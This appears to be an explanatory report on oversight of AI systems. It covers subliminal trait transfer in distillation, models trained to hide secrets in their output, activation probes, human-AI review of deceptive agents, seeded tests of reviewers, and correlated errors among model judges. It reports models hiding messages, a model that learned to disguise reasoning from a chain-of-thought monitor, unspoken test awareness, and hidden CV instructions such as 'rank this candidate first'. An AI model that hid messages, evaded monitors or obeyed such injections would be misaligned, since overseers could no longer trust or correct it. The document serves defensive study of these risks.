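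The effect depends heavily on which model the student is built on. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number lists written by a cat-loving Qwen model. A student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. One built on Meta's Llama did so in only a few percent, up from 0 of 1,000 before training. In *Beyond Owls*, the letter-counting skill did not transfer at all to a model from another family. Training on data from an unrelated model therefore looks like a useful but incomplete precaution. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other research in which traits hidden in ordinary prose, instead of numbers, did cross between families.

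Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. It appeared when they trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, one student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. These findings come from models that anyone can download. Cloud and colleagues saw stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

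The steganographic gap would be a poor test for such data, because reading the lists helps nobody and the effect appears only after training. A developer could train a trial copy on the data and question it, but would need to know what to ask. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that earlier methods for finding or blocking subliminal traits also require the defender to know the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait without any questioning, by matching the changes that training made inside the student to the directions that represent particular words in the original model.

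### Reading a model's internal activity

A message that leaves no trace in the text may still leave one in the model that wrote it. To produce each token, a model calculates thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. If the model is hiding a secret in its output, the secret has to influence those numbers first. Researchers can look for that influence with a probe, a simple program trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the model is handling a password.

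In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to leak secrets, then tested probes on those models. Each prompt contained a four-letter secret, which the model had to hide in a fluent, ordinary-looking answer. The most successful model passed on all four letters in 78% of test cases.

Output statistics were of little use for catching models that hid a secret in their text. Any additional training changes how a model writes, so a change doesn't prove that the model is hiding something, and the researchers showed mathematically that a lot of hidden data can fit within the normal range. Probes of the later layers worked better, identifying the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the leaking models than in the original ones. The difference remained even when nobody could recover the secret from the output.

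A company that downloads a model and suspects tampering could therefore use a probe, but it would need the original model for comparison and would have to know what kind of secret to look for. The 33% is also the best case, and the company cannot tell from a difference in average accuracy how often it would wrongly flag a model that had not been tampered with.

A newer approach does not require investigators to choose a target in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under investigation. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training both together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible encourages descriptions that contain what was in the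 activations.

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had made to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused the misbehaviour.

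The method has a weakness: training rewards the two copies for accurate reconstruction, not for honest or readable descriptions, so in principle they could develop a private code. In all three Claude models the researchers tested, the descriptions became more informative during training, which suggests that this had not happened to any great extent but doesn't guarantee that a particular description is true or complete.

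Anthropic has since made such monitoring a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its goal of explaining the company's models completely. One reason is that reading a model's output may soon catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can reason this way doesn't need a hidden message, so the difficulty of steganographic reasoning offers less protection than it first seems to.

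Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly because output may become less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

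Training a model against a lie detector also risks teaching it to evade the detector. Schulz and colleagues cite a related experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its chain of thought learned to disguise the reasoning that the monitor penalised. Keeping a probe out of training avoids that particular pressure and leaves the probe available as a separate check on the finished model. However, only people with access to the model's activations can run the probe. For most commercial models, that means the company that built the model or outsiders it has given access.

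## Which reviewing tasks should go to machines, and which should stay with people?

People and language models miss different deceptions. A person cannot see invisible characters in a file, while a model can silently correct a false statement that a careful reader would have questioned. In principle, the two together should catch more than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and recent experiments have measured it on material that both people and models could read. The results are useful for deciding how to divide the work, but they need some adjustment for deceptions that people cannot perceive.

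### Measuring complementarity

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, sort every item by whether the human answer and the AI answer are correct. They then define:

- opportunity = share of items where the human is right and the AI is wrong
- risk = share of items where the AI is right and the human is wrong
- ceiling = the AI's accuracy + opportunity

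The ceiling is the score of a perfect chooser, who picks a correct answer whenever the person or the model has one. It depends on which items each gets wrong as well as how many. If both score 65%, the ceiling is 65% when they fail on the same items and 100% when they never fail on the same item. A perfect chooser can beat the better of the two by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

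The researchers collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had sabotaged its task, or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. In total, 416 paid online raters made 35,613 judgments, some with AI help and some without. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Without help, they compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as follows:

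| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The ceiling is 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, well above either side alone. People also complemented the model better than a second model did. On a scale where 0 means two reviewers' errors are unrelated and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, the correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate overall.

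The researchers looked for tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the ceiling probably overstates what people could add in everyday reviewing. They rejected a test of finding back doors in programs, for example, because a model already scored 95.8% on it. The raters were not specialists, and stronger models are now available.

### Why combining answers rarely helped

A real team has no perfect chooser. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of AI help for the raters. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

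| | Without help | Sonnet's proposed answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Human accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

People corrected far fewer of the model's errors but did better where the model was right, so overall accuracy barely changed. A reviewing team that tracked only overall accuracy would not notice that its human members had begun to repeat the model's mistakes.

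The smaller questions often left people little to do. On one dataset, Gemini answered 96% of them in advance. On the deception dataset Liar's Bench, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but also suggested the right one, only 11% of the people who chose a suggestion chose the right one. The researchers could not show that they had assigned raters to the conditions at random, so these comparisons are not a proper experiment. The assistants also could not search the web, which may explain part of a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions.

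The researchers also collected human and AI answers separately and had a program choose between them, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sides. The program failed to detect the model's errors because models can repeat a mistake consistently. On unsafe household tasks, it rejected 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time.

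*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar result in May, with 1,886 items and 420 people. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also showed people the model's two likeliest answers on the items where it was least confident. People adopted one of these suggestions 61% of the time even when the model was wrong.

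### Which deceptions each side catches

Three of the datasets in Xu and colleagues' study consisted of conversations or agent records in which an AI might be deceiving someone. People and GPT-5-mini judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

| Deception | People correct | GPT-5-mini correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tutor secretly steers the user towards an unsafe action | 83.3% | 81.7% |
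| An assistant defends a false answer | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| An agent carries out a hidden harmful task alongside its real one | 42.2% | 57.8% |

Both scored poorly on the harmful agents. Of the 106 records in the full dataset, 71 were deceptive, so a reviewer who called every one suspicious would have scored about 67%.

People and the model tended to make different errors, which is useful for dividing the work. With the tutors, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as a conversation that gradually led the user to hand over a researcher's email address, but they missed technical threats that it caught, such as suspicious links presented as learning material. With the agents, people recognised familiar kinds of fraud, while the model caught wrong payment amounts buried in routine work. These patterns come from reading a small number of disagreements, so they are only suggestive.

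On the deception datasets, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance, so it was useless for deciding which of these cases to give to people. Splitting the task into smaller questions did even worse, giving a wrong verdict on all 17 deception items in the test. In one conversation, a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the review into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

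Shi and colleagues found a different contrast in reports about insider trading, where Sonnet was better at finding deception and people were better at recognizing honest reports. Sonnet wrongly accused the AI assistant of deception in 31 cases that people judged correctly, while people wrongly accused it in two that Sonnet judged correctly. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed.

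The topic of a case is a weak basis for choosing its reviewer, at least when the choice has to come before anyone has examined the case. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules, based largely on the earlier study, that sent social manipulation to people and technical threats to machines. On Liar's Bench, the rules did 4.6 points better than the AI alone but 7.0 points worse than people alone. Across all eight datasets, they brought no overall improvement.

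### When people reject a correct accusation

People can also reject help that they should accept. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people short statements, half of them lies, about events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline. A slider beside each statement displayed the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants gave their own verdict on an identical slider. The researchers had invented the detector and generated its verdicts to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

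With the accurate detector, people moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards "truth" on the 100-point scale, but moved its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points towards "lie". The researchers scored how well the final verdicts separated lies from truths, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 when people made the final decision. With the inaccurate detector, people scored 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's 0.54 alone.

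People adjusted the detector's verdicts most when it was most confident that someone was lying. This is partly because a verdict at the end of the slider can only move one way. But their changes to "truth" verdicts did not grow with confidence in the same way, so the slider does not explain everything. Participants who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart from it more. Loconte and colleagues also point to people's tendency to assume honesty and the negative social consequences of calling someone a liar.

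An AI reviewer that finds an invisible instruction can display the decoded words and their place in the file, and a separate program can confirm them. People therefore need not take the accusation on trust, as they had to with the lie detector, which gave only a number that they could not check by rereading the statement.

People sometimes act on a warning they cannot fully check. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 people discussed decisions such as hiring or investing with an AI adviser, which in some conversations had a secret aim. For half the participants, a second model read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The adviser achieved its secret aim 65.4% of the time without the warnings and 30.4% with them.

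When the adviser was honest, the warnings lowered the share of conversations that ended in the right decision by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, for example, the second model often wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates as manipulation. When an honest assistant asked for access to a folder, warned users often offered something narrower, such as uploading a single file. That is a sensible response to an uncertain warning, and a system that could only allow or block the request could not have offered that option.

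These warnings were written advice instead of a number, which may be why people used them better than the participants in the lie-detector study did. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### When a person can see nothing

People in all these experiments had at least some chance of noticing the problem, but nobody can see invisible characters on an ordinary screen. An invented example shows how much this difference matters.

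Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 files, 20 of which hide something in invisible characters. A person reads every file on an ordinary screen and calls them all clean. An AI reviewer catches 18 of the 20 and raises 30 false alarms. The person is right about the 980 harmless files, for an accuracy of 98.0%. The AI makes 32 mistakes, two misses and 30 false alarms, for an accuracy of 96.8%. The person has the higher accuracy despite catching none of the 20 files with hidden content.

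The complementarity formulas are also misleading here. The opportunity is 3.0%, because the person is right about the 30 files that the AI wrongly flagged. The risk is 1.8%, and the ceiling is 96.8% + 3.0% = 99.8%. These figures make the person's contribution look large, but automatically marking every file "clean" would add just as much, because the person called those 30 files clean without being able to tell them from the others.

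What the person can add depends on what the AI displays:

| Method | Hidden items found (of 20) | False alarms left | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone, ordinary screen | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| AI alone | 18 | 30 | 96.8% |
| AI flags files, person checks them on an ordinary screen | 0 | 0 | 98.0% |
| AI flags files and displays what it found, person sorts them perfectly | 18 | 0 | 99.8% |
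| Same display, but the person dismisses 6 real cases and keeps 3 false alarms | 12 | 3 | 98.9% |

If the AI passes on only the names of the 48 flagged files, the person opens them, sees nothing wrong and clears them all, including the 18 real cases. If the AI also shows the hidden characters and the decoded text, the person can tell an instruction to steal passwords from a Persian word that needs an invisible non-joiner. At two minutes per file, checking the 48 takes about an hour and a half, compared with 33 hours for reading all 1,000.

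Loconte and colleagues found that people were reluctant to accept accusations, and the last row allows for this, although the numbers are invented. Even this imperfect reviewer finds 12 more hidden items than someone working from an ordinary screen. The AI's two misses remain in every row because the person receives only the flagged files. Counting such misses requires a separate test with known answers.

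Showing people hidden characters gives them material they did not have, whereas the Sonnet suggestions that led raters to copy a model's mistakes gave an opinion about material they could already read. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw its evidence without its verdict. A screen for reviewing hidden text could likewise show the decoded words first and withhold the AI's opinion until the person has recorded a judgment. This design is reasonable but unproven, because none of these experiments tested people on invisible characters.

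### Dividing the work into four steps

Reviewing a file for concealment involves four kinds of work, which need not go to the same reviewer.

| Step | Question | Who should do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Does the file contain anything a reader would not see? | Machine |
| Decoding | What does the hidden part say or do? | Machine |
| Judging intent | Is it there to deceive, and whom? | Person for short, readable findings; AI and person together for long programs |
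| Deciding what to do | Should we publish, hold or delete the file, or report its author? | Person, except for temporary holds |

Machines should search for deceptions people cannot perceive, because an unaided person contributes nothing to that search, as Tran and colleagues' study showed with exact copies of web addresses. A scanner is enough for most invisible characters, and an AI reviewer can search material whose danger lies in its meaning. People still have to decide what the machine should look for, and they should be able to report anything that seems odd. Their reports matter most for manipulation in plain language, which people sometimes notice when a model does not.

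An ordinary program should do the decoding wherever one exists, because it gives the same result every time and anyone can rerun it. Language models are less dependable at this and may invent a message, as Claude did in Hellmeier's test. For compiled programs, a model can explain the decompiler's output.

People are most useful for judging intent, provided someone has already made the hidden content readable. The decoded text alone may not show intent. The NeurIPS referee who blamed a paper's authors for hidden text could read it, but did not know that the conference had put it there.

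Several thousand lines of unfamiliar code are harder for a person to judge than a one-line instruction. In Doria and colleagues' study, the strongest models matched the best people and worked much faster, so an AI reviewer should make the first assessment of long programs. Its report should cite the exact lines behind each claim, because models sometimes invent their analyses. A person can then check the most important lines without reading the whole program.

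A person should decide whether to delete a developer's work or accuse a researcher of misconduct, and should answer for that decision, because a wrong finding can cause serious harm. Holding a new upload for a day is easy to reverse, while waiting for a person to review it can let a harmful file spread. Programmers downloaded the GlassWorm extensions thousands of times within days. A marketplace can let a machine impose the hold and require a person to confirm any lasting penalty.

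Some systems handle too much material even for this. No staff could have read every email that Microsoft's scanner flagged during the phishing campaign. People can still set the rule for blocking messages, examine a sample of the results and hear complaints from senders. This gives them real control over how the system treats a class of messages, but it doesn't ensure that a person reads any given message.

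### The case for keeping people in every step

Figures from Shi and colleagues partly support the objection that people should take part in every step, including the search. Human errors overlapped less with a model's errors than a second model's did, and on all eight datasets people correctly answered some questions that both Sonnet and Gemini got wrong. Replacing people with another model would lose those corrections. In the household tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

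People are also immune to invisible instructions in a file because they never read them, whereas an AI reviewer may follow them and report the file as clean. But people who only approve a machine's findings may pay less attention over time. Research on cockpits and other automated workplaces found that operators with heavy workloads monitor a machine less carefully when they trust it more.

These are good reasons to keep people involved where they can perceive the deception, but not to have them search an ordinary screen for invisible characters. A person whose errors are independent of the machine's helps only if they sometimes catch what the machine misses, and in the 1,000-file example the person never finds a hidden item. The hidden instruction cannot influence the person, but that does not help much either, because the person notices neither the instruction nor its effect on the AI.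 A simple scanner is a better second check because it can detect the characters and cannot follow instructions in the text.

A human check that cannot work may even do harm. Other people may look less carefully because they assume someone has already examined the file. A human reviewer who can overrule the machine can also discard its correct findings, as in the third row of the table. Loconte and colleagues observed a milder version of this when human decisions lowered an accurate detector's score from 0.90 to 0.76.

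People can help with the search if they have different information from the machine. In LayerX's experiment, for example, a person looking at the displayed page could see the dangerous instructions that the AI assistants missed. The most useful people to add are those who see the page as its readers will, or who know how an organisation normally works. Adding another person who sees the same clean-looking screen helps very little.

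### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these questions into legal duties. Its rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk AI systems. These would include software that screens job applications, and applicants can hide instructions to such software in their CVs. An AI reviewer that checks files for a software marketplace would not normally count as high-risk.

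The article requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
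- interpret its output correctly, using the tools available
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Software that screens job applications would normally fall under the earlier date.

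Suppose an applicant hides "rank this candidate first" in a CV using invisible tag characters, and the software follows the instruction. The overseer sees an ordinary career history and a high score. Even an overseer who can reverse the ranking and knows the danger of trusting machines too much has no reason to object, because nothing on the screen suggests that anything is wrong.

A person who cannot perceive invisible characters can probably still provide the oversight that Article 14 describes, if the system makes those characters visible. The article expressly mentions interface tools and methods of interpretation, and it does not require overseers to rely on unaided eyesight. A screen that marks the hidden characters, shows the decoded instruction and lets the overseer rerun the ranking without that instruction would make the anomaly detectable. Showing only the clean-looking CV and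 the score would be hard to reconcile with a duty to enable people to notice anomalies. This is an interpretation of the text, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave room for argument about how much protection a particular system needs.

Adding people would not make up for a poor display, because two people reading the same CV on an ordinary screen would both miss the hidden instruction. A second person can help when the task is comparing faces. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

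An overseer with a good display still depends on the software behind it. If that software misses a hidden character, the CV looks clean and the person has no reason to question it. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate for such tools.

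## What would justify trusting a reviewer that reports finding nothing?

If a machine reports that a file contains a hidden instruction, anyone can check the claim by displaying the characters or running the decoder again. The only way to check a report that nothing is hidden is to search the file again. A person doing that search cannot see invisible characters, and if another machine also finds nothing, its report needs checking too.

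People check the files an AI reviewer flags, so they discover its false alarms in the course of normal work. Files it passes go straight to their readers, so its misses usually go unnoticed and may only surface once the deception has done visible harm.

When a scanner reports that a file contains none of the code points on a list, another program can quickly confirm it by checking a finite series of numbers. That report doesn't cover characters missing from the list or harmful instructions in plain English. An AI reviewer's report of "nothing suspicious" covers far more, but nobody can confirm it this way. *The End of Code Review* (2026) points out that human reviewers who are unsure about a change will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve it.

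Developers can make an AI reviewer's all-clear partly checkable by requiring the reviewer to list its work, including the files it read, the encoded strings it found and what each string decoded to. An ordinary program can then compare the list with the package. Such a list would have exposed one gap in the detector PyGuard, which examined only Python files. The list would not show whether the reviewer understood what it read.

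A long record of correct all-clears is weak evidence too. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 files, 50 of them deceptive, and compares two reviewers that each wrongly flag 199 harmless files.

| Reviewer | Deceptive files missed | Files passed as clean | All-clears that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 5 of 50 | 9,756 | 99.95% |
| Careless | 45 of 50 | 9,796 | 99.54% |

Both reviewers look excellent because nearly all the files were harmless. An expert who closely examined 200 files that the careless reviewer had passed would still have a 40% chance of finding no deception. To tell the two reviewers apart without extensive expert review, the marketplace needs files it already knows are deceptive.

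### Seeded tests in airport screening

Airports have the same problem because bombs in hand luggage are so rare that a screener who reports none all year could be excellent or useless. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. This is a seeded test, which measures a reviewer's miss rate by mixing known deceptive items in with real ones.

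Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require threat image projection, which shows screeners fake threats. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few of the fakes must retrain and pass a test before they can resume screening. The fakes also give screeners regular feedback and make threats less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. An AI reviewer that examines each file in a fresh session has no memory of how rare threats have been, so the main reason to plant fakes for it is probably to measure how many it catches.

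At the airport in the study, screeners missed 12% of the fake threats. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others, such as a gun on top of a small purse, lay where no attacker would put them. The screeners judged 8% of the images unrealistic when the threat was in a bag and 65% when it was among loose items in a tray.

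Unrealistic fake threats are probably easier to spot than real ones, so the true miss rate is probably above 12%. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who caught more fake threats also did better on a separate certification test.

A software marketplace could run a similar test by planting harmless files with concealed text among its real uploads. The planted files should enter the system where real ones do, because a test that gives them directly to the AI reviewer would not reveal whether an earlier step strips out invisible characters. The marketplace also needs a protected list of the planted files so it can withdraw them before anyone downloads them.

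### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a reviewer catches all 300 planted files. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher miss rate would make that score even less likely. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. For any perfect score, dividing 3 by the number of planted files gives the approximate limit.

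| Planted files | Missed | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to the kinds of concealment in the test. If 200 of the 300 files contained tag characters and 100 contained homoglyphs, the limit for homoglyphs alone would be about 3%. The test would give no limit for Base64 payloads. If a message leaves no trace in the text, an all-clear about it can't be trusted, however many planted files the test includes.

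An average miss rate across several kinds of concealment can also mislead, because attackers choose their methods. Suppose a reviewer catches everything except one rare encoding, which makes up 1% of the planted files. Its measured miss rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers the weakness and uses only that encoding succeeds every time. Testers should report a separate miss rate for each kind of concealment and keep adding kinds to the test as researchers and criminals invent them.

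### Planting errors for AI reviewers

Researchers already test AI reviewers this way on scientific papers and code. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. This weakness matters less for detecting hidden text, which adds something to a file, but a deceiver can also remove a safety check or a condition. The models that silently put the missing word "rational" back into a textbook statement had similar trouble with deletions.

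The difficulty of the planted errors affects the score as much as the reviewer does. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything, and the later versions were harder partly because they deleted text. Nobody knows how closely any of these sets resembles the errors in real papers. A marketplace could therefore get almost any miss rate by choosing easier or harder files to plant.

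Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and the worst system made 125, so some of the difference in errors caught may come from commenting more. Tests also need clean items, to show whether a reviewer can tell defective work from sound work or just objects often. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, a 2026 paper on AI-written astrophysics code, used 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. Depending on the model, the AI reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. Most of the objections to clean changes named real weaknesses, so a clean item needs careful checking before its rejection counts as a false alarm.

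The same study checked the reasons for each rejection. The reviewer in the main test rejected 46 defective changes, 44 because of the planted defect and two for something else. In a test of hidden text, this check can be exact, because a program can compare the message the reviewer decoded with the one the testers planted.

Planted items should be as rare and unremarkable as real ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gives reviewers one clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, because a single copy with all 12 would be less like a typical paper. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that its planted false claims had labels containing the word "SEED", which a language model could read as a sign that they were fake, so the model's perfect scores on them (60 of 60 and 28 of 28) were poor evidence of its ability.

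A reviewer can also do better in a test than in use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models judge whether actions by an AI agent were risky or code was correct. The models more often failed to report a bad action when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented it in a new conversation. Developers usually test such monitors on fixed examples from other sources, which hides the problem. If a coding agent will review its own work, the test should have it do the same, with the work presented as it will be in use.

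### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch some of what the first misses. Suppose each misses 10% of deceptive files, and the marketplace holds any file that either one flags. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to fail on the same files, the share is higher:

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each reviewer's miss rate, and r is the correlation between their misses. If p is 0.1 and r is 0.6, which is about the correlation Shi and colleagues measured between two models' errors, both reviewers miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4%, of the deceptive files. The second reviewer then catches only about a third of the files the first one misses, instead of the nine tenths it would catch if their misses were uncorrelated.

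Error rates also depend on how the marketplace combines the verdicts. If it held a file only when both reviewers flagged it, two independent reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful files would together miss 19%. Holding every file that either reviewer flags avoids these extra misses but causes more false alarms. Two independent reviewers that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files would together flag almost 4%.

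A seeded test can directly measure the overlap in their misses if both reviewers receive the same planted files. Out of 300 files, each would miss about 30. They would share about three of those misses if their errors were independent, and about 19 if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Testing each reviewer separately and multiplying their miss rates would predict about three shared misses even if the errors were correlated.

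### How often models make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more similar two models' mistakes are than their accuracy would produce by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

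*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

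Adding more models helps much less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

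When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges who agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Even so, agreement among the nine models is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

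Newer models still tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of one set of questions, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On another set, about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

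The evidence is mixed on whether to choose a reviewer from a different company. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies overlapped about as much (0.42) as Google's models did with each other (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The table applies some of these correlations to the two reviewers that each miss 10%.

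| Pair of reviewers | Correlation | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

These percentages are only a guide, because the studies counted all errors, not just misses, and none tested reviewers on hidden text. The overlap in missed hidden text could be larger or smaller.

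Choosing reviewers that differ more in design may help more than choosing reviewers from different companies. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). A weak but different reviewer is therefore better used to flag files for closer review than to outvote a strong one.

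In a small test on code and documents, Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) found that one review by the model that wrote the material plus one by another model caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the model that wrote it. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also lacked the raw output from the original model's reviews, so the result only weakly supports mixing models.

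### Whether models favour their own kind

A reviewer that favours text from similar models would be a poor check on them. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

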